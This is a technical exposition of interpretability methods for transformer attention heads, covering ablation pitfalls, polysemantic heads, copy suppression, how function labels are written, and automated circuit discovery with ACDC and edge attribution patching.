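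In both cases the whole head was missing from the results, so the researchers could notice a gap in the explanation. But if a head has two roles and the corruption affects only one, the head still gets a score, and nothing in the results suggests that the other role is missing.

Zero ablation can detect a role that both prompts use, which resampling misses, but its results are harder to interpret. If zeroing a head has a large effect and resampling it has none, the head may have such a role, or the zeros may just have disrupted the model. A new corruption that targets the suspected role can help decide between these explanations, as replacing "param" did for head 0.2.

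### Several roles or general damage

Researchers have also used ablation to show that a head has several roles, by measuring its effect on more than one task. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* attributes features to head 10.2 in GPT-2 small that suggested two unrelated jobs. One is copying a digit from earlier in the text, such as the 8 when "Image 2/8" precedes "Image 5/8". The other is completing web addresses, such as the random-looking characters after "pic.twitter.com/". The researchers made a synthetic dataset for each job and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. On both datasets, ablating head 10.2 changed the model's average loss (its penalty for giving the right token a low probability) more than ablating any other head in the layer.

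This is decent evidence for two roles, especially since the features had suggested both tasks in advance. But a head would also rank first among the 12 heads on both datasets if removing it damaged the model's predictions on all kinds of text. The head is also a backup name mover in the IOI circuit, which might look like a third role, although copying names and copying digits could be the same job.

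General damage is a more serious problem for a test in Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* They studied MaskGIT, a transformer that generates images by filling in missing pieces, and wanted to know whether its heads mix up properties such as colour and shape. Their test has four steps:

1. Take two images that differ in one property, such as a red square and a blue square, and compute the model's summary vector for each, scaled to length 1.
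2. Take the dot product of the two vectors as a measure of how similar the images are to the model.
3. Set one head's queries, keys and values to zero and compute the similarity again.
4. Count the head as affecting that property if the similarity changes by more than 0.005, and as polysemantic if it affects more than one property.

Fewer heads were polysemantic by this measure when the researchers also trained the model to predict its own internal representations of the missing pieces. That comparison may well be meaningful, but the test can count a head as polysemantic even if the head carries no information about any property. For example, if a head adds the same vector to the summary of every image, removing it makes the summaries less similar, whether the images differ in colour, shape or size.

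The threshold is low enough for this to matter. In an invented example, two summary vectors share a part of length 3, and each also has its own part of length 1. The three parts are at right angles to each other, so the similarity of the vectors is 9/10, or 0.90. If one head supplies a tenth of the shared part, removing that head lowers the similarity to 7.29/8.29, or 0.88. This drop is about four times the threshold.

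Farid and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on MLP neurons. They identified the neurons relevant to colour and those relevant to shape, zeroed each group, and measured the drop in accuracy on new combinations of properties:

| Training | Neurons zeroed | Drop where colour varies | Drop where shape varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the second objective | Colour | 38 points | 5 points |
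| With the second objective | Shape | 6 points | 41 points |
| Standard | Colour | 18 points | 15 points |
| Standard | Shape | 14 points | 17 points |

With the second objective, each ablation mostly affected one property, so general damage can't explain those results. The researchers attribute the even drops in the standard model to neurons that serve both properties, but general damage would produce much the same pattern.

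A similar control would work for heads. For head 10.2, the control would be to also ablate it on tasks that need neither digit copying nor web addresses, and to ablate other heads with outputs of similar size. A large effect on the two suspected tasks and little effect elsewhere would rule out general damage, but the head could still have one broad role that serves both tasks.

### One corruption per role

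Resample ablation misses any role whose information the corruption leaves unchanged, so an analyst can use it to measure roles separately. If a corruption changes only the information that role A uses, only role A contributes to the measured effect. For the invented head P, corrupting role A's information would give +2.0, corrupting role B's would give −1.5, and corrupting both at once would give +0.5. The analyst would then know that the two roles have opposing effects. If the joint corruption gave a different value, its difference from +0.5 would be the interaction between the roles.

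Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, applied this approach to five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The prompts list facts such as "O is true" and rules such as "If O then U", and ask whether some other letter is true. The model writes out its reasoning step by step, following worked examples in the prompt. In each step it chooses a known fact as a premise, decides whether to add another premise, and chooses a rule to apply. The researchers designed five corruptions around these decisions:

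| What they changed | Decision affected | Suspected roles |
|---|---|---|
| A given fact | Which premise to use | Reading facts; selecting a premise |
| The conditions of two rules | Whether to add another premise | Reading conditions; matching them to known facts |
| The content of two rules | Which rule to apply | Reading rules; selecting a rule by its content |
| The premise just chosen | Which rule to apply | Reading the premise; selecting a rule that fits it |
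| The search order in the worked examples | Which premise to use | Reading the order; following it |

They patched each head in two places for every corruption. Patching at the changed tokens tests whether the head reads the information, and patching at the token just before the decision tests whether it helps make the decision. They scored each head by how much of the logit difference patching it restored. This gives ten rankings of the same heads, two for each corruption.

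Some heads came near the top of several rankings. Head 24 of layer 17 in one model helps to select both premises and rules, and two heads in layer 10 read both the content of rules and the premise just chosen. Nguyen and colleagues call such heads polysemantic. The rankings show that these heads carry different information under different corruptions, but the roles may be related. Selecting a premise and selecting a rule could both be cases of finding an item that meets a condition. The two corruptions that affect the choice of rule test the same decision, so some overlap between their rankings is unsurprising.

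The method also depends on how cleanly each corruption isolates a role. For example, changing a fact requires changing the list of known facts that the model has written out, so the corruption affects heads that read either one. The method still misses any role that no corruption targets.

For three of the decisions, Nguyen and colleagues also zeroed the highest-ranked heads, about 3% of each model's heads, and compared this with zeroing the same number of random heads, including random heads from the same layers. Accuracy on individual reasoning steps fell to nearly zero, far below the level with random heads removed. One model, phi-4, scored close to chance on two established reasoning tests, but its output kept the right format and it still added each new conclusion to its list of known facts, which is good evidence against a general breakdown. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge,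 also fell, though by less. The researchers acknowledge that some of the damage may come from using zeros as the replacement value.

### Backup heads

Even a well-targeted corruption can miss a role if other heads compensate for its loss, which researchers call self-repair. A backup head does little in normal use but takes over when another head is missing. Self-repair explains why removing all three name movers in the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

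Compensation can affect one role of a head and not another, which distorts their apparent relative importance. Suppose role A of a head contributes 2.0 and role B contributes 0.6. When an experimenter ablates the head, later heads make up for 1.6 of role A's contribution, but nothing replaces role B's. The measured effect is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. Most of it comes from role B, although role A contributes more than three times as much when the model runs normally.

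A head's backup role is also hard to find by ablating that head alone. Ablating head 10.2 on IOI prompts while the name movers are working doesn't test what it does in their absence. To see that role, the analyst has to remove the name movers first and then measure how much head 10.2 contributes.

Freezing later heads at their original outputs, as path patching does, reduces the problem because those heads can't react to the ablation. This measures a head's direct effect on the logits, but it blocks any real influence the head has through those later heads. Comparing the frozen and unfrozen results shows how much the rest of the model changes the effect, but not whether the difference is self-repair or an ordinary indirect effect. Freezing doesn't help with redundancy, because the redundant heads supply the same information all along and don't have to react to the ablation.

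Nguyen and colleagues found that the top 30 or so heads for choosing a premise or a rule restored nearly all of the logit difference, while most of the sets of reading heads restored much less. They suspect that many heads read the same facts and rules, so removing a few does little harm. They also found that MMLU scores fell more when they zeroed the heads for three decisions together than when they zeroed the heads for one, and suggest that the larger ablation left fewer backups. But it also removed about three times as many heads, which could do more damage even if there were no backups. The redundancy hypothesis is plausible, and testing it would require ablating suspected backups alone and then together with the heads they replace.

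### When one head carries most of a behaviour

Whole-head ablation sometimes gives a clear and accurate result. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how models choose between singular and plural verbs. After "The key to the cabinet" the next word should be "is", and after "The keys to the cabinet" it should be "are". They measured the gap $G$, the average log of how many times more probable the right verb is than the wrong one, and scored each head at the final position in two ways:

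$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{mean}}}{G}, \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G_{\text{other}}}$$

$G_{\text{mean}}$ is the gap after mean ablation. $G_{\text{swap}}$ is the gap after giving the head its output from the matching sentence with the other number, and $G_{\text{other}}$ is the gap when the model reads that other sentence in full. All of these gaps compare the same two verbs in the same order, so $G_{\text{other}}$ is negative. (Higher necessity means that a head is more necessary here, while on the scale that Nguyen and colleagues use, *lower* necessity means more necessary.)

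In Pythia-1B, a model with 128 heads, one head in layer 13 scores 67% on necessity and 68% on sufficiency. No other head scores above about 14% on both measures. Mean ablation of this head reduces the gap between the right and wrong verbs from 3.48 to 1.15, so the model still prefers the right verb on average. Swapping in the head's output from the other sentence brings the gap to −1.25, so the model prefers the wrong verb. The swap has a larger effect because it both removes the right information and adds the wrong information.

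The researchers also examined ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M that differ only in random seed. In seven of the ten, the leading head scores above 50% on both measures. The lower of its two scores ranges from 32% to 88% across the runs, so a single dominant head is common but not guaranteed.

Yao and colleagues then split the layer 13 head's output, which has 256 dimensions, into one direction and everything else. They trained a search to find the direction that best controls the choice of verb, and mean-ablated each part separately:

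| Part ablated | Gap afterwards | Fall in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 1.15 | 2.33 |
| One direction | 1.01 | 2.47 |
| The other 255 dimensions | 3.64 | −0.16 |

The separate effects add up to 2.31, and the effect of the whole head is 2.33. The effects are therefore nearly additive, with very little interaction and only slight cancellation, so treating the head as one unit gives nearly the right answer for this task.

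But the 67% measures how much of the agreement behaviour depends on the head, so it doesn't show how much of the head's work concerns agreement. The other 255 dimensions barely affect the choice of verb, so the score would be the same whether they were idle or important for a dozen other tasks.

A low score is just as uninformative about a head's other roles. Early in Pythia-1B's training, at step 2,000, a head in layer 15 ranked first, with about 49% on the lower of its two measures. By the end of training its score had dropped to 4%, although the model still chose the right verbs in about 95% of the sentence pairs. The head may have taken on other roles, or it may now do very little. Yao and colleagues tested only agreement, so finding out would require examining the head on a broad sample of text, as Luger and colleagues did with the line-width head.

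## Naming a head's function from a single task

Wang and colleagues called head 10.7 of GPT-2 small a negative name mover because, at the end of an IOI prompt, it attends to a name and lowers that name's score. The label accurately summarizes their experiments. But the circuit diagram gives no other information about the head, so readers can easily assume the label describes what the head does on any text, including text without names.

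In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) label each head by its role on the prompt under study, but they caution that they generally don't expect a head to have only that role on broader text.

A label from one task can mislead in three ways:

- It may be true but cover only one role of several. "Line width" is a good name for what one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 does at newlines, but the head also joins up split years and split words.
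- It may describe a special case of one broader role. A head that seems to pick the answer to multiple-choice questions may pick out relevant content in any kind of text.
- It may name the effect on the task and not the operation behind it. "Negative name mover" tells the reader that a name's score goes down, but not how the head chooses which name to lower.

These errors need different corrections. If a head has several roles, the analyst should split it. If it has one broad role, the analyst should broaden the label, because splitting the head would divide a single role. If the label names only an effect, the analyst needs further experiments to find the operation that produces it.

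### Head 10.7 on ordinary text

*Copy Suppression* re-described head 10.7 using OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. Take the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. Layers before the head predict that the next word is "love", because "love" has just appeared.
2. At "and", the head detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

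On an IOI prompt, the name movers do the first step by predicting "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's score. The head seems to specialise in names only because the model is about to copy a name on these prompts. The label "negative name mover" therefore describes a special case, and it gives the head's effect but not the operation that produces it.

Other prompts suggested other labels for the same head:

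| Prompts | Apparent role of head 10.7 | Explanation by copy suppression |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Lowers the right name | Name movers predict that name |
| A repeated sequence of random tokens | Works against induction | Induction heads predict the next token of the sequence |
| IOI with the name movers ablated | Helps to repair the damage | There is less of a prediction to suppress, so the head lowers the right name less |
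| A false statement, then a prompt to complete it again | Helps the model recall the fact | Other heads copy the false answer |

In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 has the strongest effect of any head both in lowering the prediction of the correct name on IOI prompts and in opposing induction on random tokens. Head 10.7 and the other negative name mover, head 11.10, together account for 39% of the self-repair that follows ablation of the name movers.

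The researchers also checked the description on text they had not designed. They mean-ablated the head across OpenWebText and sampled from the 5% of predictions where this had the greatest effect. In 80% of the sample, the same token was among the model's ten most likely next tokens just before the head, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most.

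They then examined the head's weights, which do not depend on the choice of prompts. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself is among the ten whose scores fall most when the head attends to it. For 95.7%, a query that contains a prediction of the token matches that token's key better than any other key. The exceptions to the first result include many function words, such as "of" and "the".

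The head also suppresses close variants of a word. After "prisons", for example, it may lower "prison" most. When the word it attended to ranked second to tenth among the words it lowered most, the word ranked first was usually a close variant.

### Measuring the share that a label explains

To measure how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains, the researchers removed everything else the head does:

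1. They split the head's output at each position into one contribution from each earlier token it attends to.
2. They kept the contributions from the 5% of those tokens that earlier layers predicted most strongly, and replaced the others with averages.
3. From each contribution they kept, they removed everything except the part that lowers the score of the token it came from.

They compared the model's predictions with this reduced head to its normal predictions:

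$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{reduced}}}{\bar D_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Here $\bar D_{\text{reduced}}$ is the average KL divergence from the normal predictions when the reduced head replaces the original. $\bar D_{\text{ablated}}$ is the same average after mean-ablating the head's direct effect on the output. The result was 76.9% overall and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where ablating the head mattered most.

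The 76.9% figure is based on KL divergence, which for small changes grows with the square of the change in the logits. The unexplained 23.1% therefore corresponds to a logit error about 48% as large as the error from ablating the head, since $0.48^2 \approx 0.23$, so the reduced head doesn't get the logits 76.9% right. When the researchers instead used the absolute change in the model's loss, which isn't squared, the share was 45%.

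The researchers also applied the same reduction to the other heads in the last three layers, which gives a baseline for the figure. None scored as high as head 10.7, but many scored above 50%, so such a score is only weak evidence that a head does copy suppression.

The reduction keeps the head's real attention weights on the selected tokens, so it doesn't test whether copy suppression explains those weights. In a stricter test, the researchers recomputed the attention to each token using only the part of the residual stream that predicts that token, and left the head's output side intact. This explained only 25% of the head's effect. Allowing for variants of a word and fitting two correction factors for each token raised the share to 61%.

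The researchers take this as a sign that the head has other important functions. That is possible, but in 39 of the 57 worst failures the head attended most to a capitalised word, and they suspect that many of these were copy suppression that their test did not recognise. The evidence that copy suppression is the head's main role is good, though its weak point is the explanation of how strongly the head attends to each token.

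### Facts and falsehoods

The case in the last row of the table above let researchers test two labels against each other. Ortu and colleagues had earlier described heads 10.7 and 11.10 as factual recall heads, using prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2 small usually repeats the false answer. Campregher, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), and the model gave the true answer to 4% of 10,000 prompts. Multiplying the two heads' attention to the false answer by ten raised this to 53%.

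Heads that recognise falsehoods could produce this result, and so could heads that suppress any copied answer. Prompts containing true statements can help distinguish the two explanations. On these prompts, strengthening a head that suppresses only falsehoods should have little effect, while strengthening a copy suppressor should make the model worse at repeating the truth.

The researchers replaced every false answer in the prompts with the true one. As they strengthened the heads, the share of correct answers fell steadily, to below 90% at five times the normal attention and below 70% at ten times, which favours copy suppression as the explanation of what the heads do.

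Multiplying attention by ten pushes the model into states it would never reach by itself, so general disruption could account for some of the fall. But when the researchers did the same to random heads in the same layers on the original prompts, the model mostly kept repeating the false answer. Disturbing most heads this way therefore doesn't stop the copying.

A second check also gave evidence against factual recall. In 62% of the prompts, the true answer was part of the subject's name, so the model could copy it from there. With the heads at ten times their normal attention, the model gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts and 23% of the rest. Suppressing one copied answer seems to help mainly when the model can copy the true answer from the subject's name.

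The same study found heads whose label would depend on the mix of prompts. In the larger model Pythia-6.9B, head 24.5 favours the false answer when the answer is a location and the true answer when it is a language. Its average effect over the dataset is close to zero (0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78), so an analyst who looked only at the average would probably not label it.

### Inhibition that is partly boosting

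The label "S-inhibition" in the IOI circuit also names an effect. S-inhibition heads make the name movers attend more to "Mary" than to "John", and the label implies that they do so by suppressing attention to "John". *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* traced one path from the attention layer that contains three of the induction heads, through S-inhibition head 8.6, to name mover 9.9. The SAE features on this path encode whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and".

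In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name first appears after "and". The features reduce the name mover's attention to the name in that position, "John", which is inhibition, as the label implies. If the sentence begins "When John and Mary", the repeated name first appears before "and", and the features *increase* attention to the name after "and", "Mary". The outcome is the same, but the head promotes the right name instead of suppressing the wrong one.

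Eight pairs of features accounted for 62% of the variation in these attention scores across 100 prompts. Because the researchers examined only one path, they concluded that S-inhibition heads work partly by boosting the right name, not that the original label was wrong. An analyst who relied on the label alone would expect no change in the name mover's attention to "Mary".

### The answer-selection head

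The multiple-choice label came from a careful study of one prompt. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended and gave it three options. They wrote each head's attention score as a sum of interactions between features at the position it attends from and features at the position it attends to. A small group of heads attended to the right option because "correct answer" features there interacted with features that are active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The researchers tested this mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" features on the right option and adding them to a wrong one.

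There was already a hint of a broader role, because the "correct answer" features also interacted with a part of the query that is the same on every input. The heads therefore tend somewhat to attend to correct answers at all times, and a multiple-choice question strengthens this tendency.

Luger and colleagues found no clusters in the activations of one of these heads. They then compared how the head worked in a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. In all three, it attended to and copied content that the model had marked as relevant. But different features marked the content in each case, and the multiple-choice query feature was never active together with the sentiment key feature.

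This could be one role or several roles that follow the same pattern. The head's weights suggest a single role, because its key matrix brings the "correct answer" feature close to other features that mark relevant content, and its query matrix does much the same for features on the query side. Separate mechanisms for each kind of text would not require this grouping. But the evidence comes from only a few examples.

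Kamath and colleagues found heads that check statements, a more convincing case of a broad role. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model used one set of heads that attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and another set that do so if they conflict. Making the model treat "yellow" as "red" in these heads' queries was enough to change its answer from "Yes" to "No".

An analyst who had seen only this prompt might call them colour-checking heads and miss that they also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". "Checks whether two things fit together" is a better label because it covers both tasks, though the researchers don't yet know what other properties these heads can check.

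### The same-set suppression head

The HeadVis study also covered a head that attended from a country to a city outside that country in 98% of 185 test sentences. The head's weights suggest an operation that Luger and colleagues call same-set suppression, rather than the odd-one-out detection it appears to perform.

They computed the head's query for each country and its key for each city, subtracted the average query and the average key, and measured the angles between the results. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite:

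| Vectors compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| A country's query and the keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| A country's query and the keys of other cities | +0.01 |

The head's weights turn a slight similarity into a strong opposition. The four matching cities get low scores, and because attention weights must sum to 1, more attention goes to the foreign city, even though it gets no special boost. Given a list of five foreign cities from one country, an odd-one-out detector would have nothing to single out, whereas a head that only suppresses matches would score all five alike.

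Same-set suppression is a real mechanism, but it doesn't fully explain the head's behaviour on ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples don't involve places. Others involve places from a single region with no odd one out, and many are hard to classify.

Suppression only partly explains even the Zambia passage, in which the head attended from "Ivory" to an ordinary "a". It explains why attention was only 0.08 with Zambia itself, but not why it was 0.87 with Ivory Coast, about three times the median of 0.27 for the 51 other African countries the researchers tried. The researchers think they have isolated part of what the head does with places.

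### Two induction heads with different requirements

A shared label can hide differences between heads. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 small are both induction heads. An induction head's prefix is the repeated tokens just before its prediction. In "A B ... A" the prefix is only A, but in "A B C ... A B" it is the two tokens A B, and the prediction is C.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* tested both heads on random tokens with prefixes of different lengths. The induction score is a head's average attention to the token that should come next according to the earlier pattern. With a prefix of one token, head 5.5 scored 0.7 while head 5.1 scored below 0.3. With longer prefixes, head 5.1's score rose above 0.7.

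The researchers then took real passages with long prefixes and changed one token so that only one token still matched. The score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. The same difference appeared in a random sample of the training data. When head 5.1 attended to something other than the start token, it was mostly responding to long prefixes, while head 5.5 was mostly responding to short ones.

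An analyst could easily miss this difference, because a common test for induction heads repeats a long random sequence. This gives nearly every token a long prefix, so both heads would do well. On IOI prompts the prefix is a single token, because "John" first appears after "and" but later appears after a comma. This may be why the IOI circuit includes head 5.5 but not head 5.1.

The usual tests can also be too narrow, which makes the labels based on them too narrow. Luger and colleagues describe a head that matches rhymes in poetry. At "gleam" it attends to the line break after "dream", because both words have an "ee" sound, and predicts another line break. Its output side works exactly like that of an ordinary induction head, but a test that counts only exact repetitions would miss the rhyme matching.

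### Labels that are too abstract to be wrong

A label can be too broad to distinguish one head from another. Every attention head moves information between tokens, so "moves relevant information" would fit all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. A sceptic could argue that polysemantic heads are made to seem as if they have one role by broadening their labels in this way. Whether head 5.10 has one role or several depends on whether "context head" counts as a label. The proposed role of the answer-selection head, "finds content that the model is about to repeat", is only a little more specific.

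A label should predict what the head does on new inputs, and those predictions must be able to fail. The label "copy suppression" correctly predicted that head 10.7 would also suppress true answers. The line-width head did not attend strongly for 1990, although the description "joins up the two tokens of a year from 1000 to 1999" predicted that it would. Luger and colleagues accept that their description of the answer-selection head can't yet be tested this way. A person or another model could check a precise description against every example and note the exceptions.

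An analyst should check both whether the label applies when the head is active and whether the head is active when the label applies. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* did this for a single feature, the one that predicts "board" by induction. The researchers used a simple rule to find the places in a million tokens where the feature should have been active, then read all 68 cases where it was not. Many of these contained a stronger pattern that pointed to another token. The label "moves relevant information" would pass the first check for any head but fail the second, because it implies that the head is active almost everywhere.

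Good predictions don't prove that a head has only one role. The description "measures line width, joins up years or joins up words" might predict the line-width head very well, but it lists three roles. To show that these cases form a single role, the analyst needs evidence that the head treats them alike, such as the way the answer-selection head's weights bring different features together.

### Writing a label

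An analyst can avoid most of these errors by recording the scope of a label along with the label itself:

1. Name the distribution, meaning the kind of text on which the label was tested.
2. Give the positions the head writes to and the positions it reads from.
3. Describe where the head attends and what it writes, not just whether it helps or hurts on the task.
4. Examine a broad sample of text, including random examples as well as the strongest ones.
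5. Find inputs on which a rival label makes a different prediction, and test them.
6. Measure the share of the head's effect that remains when only the labelled operation is left, and apply the same procedure to other heads as a baseline. If nobody has measured the share, record that too.

Applied to four of the heads above, this gives:

| Head | Distribution | Positions | Operation | Share of the head's effect explained |
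|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7, GPT-2 small | OpenWebText | From any token to an earlier token that the model is about to repeat | Lowers that token's score | 76.9% of the direct effect, by KL divergence |
| 5.1, GPT-2 small | Random repeated tokens and training data | From the end of a repeated prefix to the token that followed it before | Promotes that token, mainly after prefixes of two or more tokens | Not measured |
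| Answer selection, Claude 3.5 Haiku | One multiple-choice question and a few other passages | From the point of answering or repeating to the relevant content | Copies that content | Not measured |
| Same-set suppression, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 185 sentences about cities | From a country to the cities listed before it | Attends less to the country's own cities; output not established | Not measured |

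## Running automated discovery with heads as nodes

Researchers found the docstring and IOI circuits by patching one part at a time and deciding by hand what to test next. Automated circuit discovery replaces this search with an algorithm that returns an unlabeled subgraph. The algorithm can only keep or delete parts the researcher defines beforehand. If everything a head writes counts as one part, the result can't show that the head has two roles.

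### How ACDC works

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, works backwards from the model's output to its input. The user supplies a graph $G$ of the model, a set of clean prompts with matched corrupted prompts, and a threshold $\tau$. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation. Let $H$ be a copy of the full graph.
2. Visit the nodes of $H$ in order, starting from the output.
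3. At each node $v$, take the incoming edges one at a time. For an edge from node $w$, replace what $w$ sends to $v$ with its corrupted value, but leave what $w$ sends to other nodes unchanged. Call the resulting graph $H_{\text{new}}$.
4. Run $H_{\text{new}}$ on the clean prompts and measure the KL divergence between its predictions and the full model's.
5. Delete the edge for good if the divergence has risen by less than the threshold, and otherwise restore it:

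$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Deleted edges keep their corrupted values for the rest of the run, so each test depends on the deletions before it. The threshold $\tau$ limits how much each deletion can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. In one docstring run, $\tau$ was 0.095 and the finished circuit had a divergence of 1.2.

The order in which ACDC tests heads matters when two heads supply the same information. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which either of two heads was enough to produce the answer. ACDC deleted the first head it tested, because the second still worked, and then had to keep the second. The finished circuit therefore left out a head that could do the same job as the one it kept.

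ACDC often gave good results on real models. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small is given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 belonged to a circuit that researchers had already found by hand. On IOI prompts it kept nine heads, all of them among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

### Three inputs but one output

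People often say that ACDC treats each head as a single node. That is a simplification. In most of the experiments, the graph gave each head separate nodes for its query, key and value, plus one for its output. An edge from an earlier head can end at just one of the three inputs, so the circuit can show that the earlier head affects where a later head attends without affecting what it copies. (The IOI run that found nine heads left out this split, and finished in eight minutes on one GPU.)

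The docstring model has 32 heads, and its graph has 1,377 edges:

- 1,248 edges run from the embedding (the model's input vectors) and from earlier heads to the queries, keys and values of later heads.
- 96 edges connect each head's query, key and value to its own output.
- 33 edges run from the embedding and the heads to the final output.

The output side of a head is coarser because a single node represents what the head writes at every token position, whatever its role there. When ACDC tests an edge from that node, it replaces the vectors at all positions at once.

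### The docstring run

For the corrupted prompts, Conmy and colleagues put random names in both the function definition and the docstring. They then compared ACDC's circuits with two versions of the manual result. The first contained the eight heads that the docstring researchers had tested, with all connections between them. The second contained the specific edges that those researchers believed mattered but had no software to test.

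| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from the full model | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, $\tau = 0.005$ | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC using logit difference, $\tau = 0.067$ | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Eight hand-found heads, all connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| ACDC, $\tau = 0.095$ | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Hand-found heads, specific edges | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

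At the lower KL threshold, ACDC beat the eight hand-found heads on both measures with just over half as many edges. At the higher threshold, it produced nearly the same circuit as the specific manual graph and scored slightly worse. These two small circuits resemble each other much more than either resembles the full model, and both have a strongly negative logit difference, meaning they score the right name below the wrong ones on average.

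The 34-edge circuit contained the five main heads of the manual circuit, including head 1.4. It also contained head 1.0, which the docstring researchers had added only because it improved performance, and showed for the first time how that head connects to the others. Three of the manual heads were missing. Head 1.2, which plays a minor part, was included at lower thresholds. Conmy and colleagues describe the other two, heads 0.2 and 0.4, as irrelevant on these prompts. The model does use them, but changing only the names can't reveal them, as the docstring researchers had already found.

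None of the circuits could show that head 1.4 has two functions: it copies the previous name at a comma and does induction at the final "param". According to the manual analysis, head 2.0 reads the copied name through its value input, while heads 3.0 and 3.6 read the induction result through their queries. In the graph, all of these edges start at the same output node. The graph shows that several later heads use head 1.4, but it would look the same if head 1.4 wrote a single result that they all used.

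The edges into the head don't help distinguish its roles either. Suppose a head has two incoming edges, $a$ and $b$, and two outgoing edges, $c$ and $d$. One role might use $a$ to produce $c$ while the other uses $b$ to produce $d$, the pairing might be reversed, or a single role might use all four edges. ACDC would keep the same four edges in each case.

Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that no one could infer the two functions from ACDC's output at any level of detail they tried on this task. They say they left out token positions to save time, not because of a fundamental limit. ACDC needs at least one run over the prompts for each edge it tests. With 40-token prompts, splitting every node by position would turn the 1,248 connections into about 50,000, not counting the edges inside heads, which would have to link different positions.

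They backed up the second point with another experiment, on sentences such as "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't", where the model has to choose a pronoun. They gave five tokens their own nodes and pooled the rest. The ACDC algorithm ran unchanged, and its circuit showed that one MLP mattered specifically at the word "is". The same approach could have separated the comma from the final "param" in the docstring task.

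### Edge attribution patching

A faster method estimates the effect of every edge at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, called it edge attribution patching, or EAP. Let $e$ be the activation that passes along an edge and $L$ a measure such as the logit difference. The estimated change in $L$ from corrupting the edge is

$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

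The first factor is how much the activation changes between the two prompts. The second is the gradient, which measures how sensitive $L$ is to small changes in the activation. The product would be exact if $L$ were linear in the activation. All edges that end at the same input share a gradient, because the input is the sum of their contributions. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore give a score for every edge, and the user keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

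ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of forward passes it needs grows at most with the square of the number of nodes. Syed and colleagues overstate the difference when they write that it grows exponentially, but using three passes instead of tens of thousands is still a huge saving.

EAP's estimates were poor on the docstring task, where they explained only 27% of the variation in the effects from real patching ($R^2 = 0.27$) and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. EAP still matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, and running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept improved the docstring result further.

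EAP creates an extra problem for heads with several roles. The activation $e$ covers all token positions, so the score is a sum over positions:

$$\Delta_e L = \sum_p (e_{p,\text{corr}} - e_{p,\text{clean}})^{\top} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{p,\text{clean}}}$$

Opposite effects at different positions can cancel, just as opposing roles can in a whole-head ablation. Taking the absolute value afterwards doesn't undo the cancellation. A later variant, position-aware EAP, avoids it by scoring positions separately.

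EAP also fails where the gradient is flat. KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed, and since it can't go lower, its gradient there is zero too. EAP would therefore give every edge a score of zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, solved this by averaging gradients over blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, their method, EAP-IG, computes

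$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}.$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$, $z_v$ is the input to $v$, and $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the two prompts. Five steps ($m = 5$) were enough. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits didn't work at all until they had 1,000 edges. EAP-IG scores edges better than EAP, but its nodes are still heads and MLPs.

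### Later methods that keep head nodes

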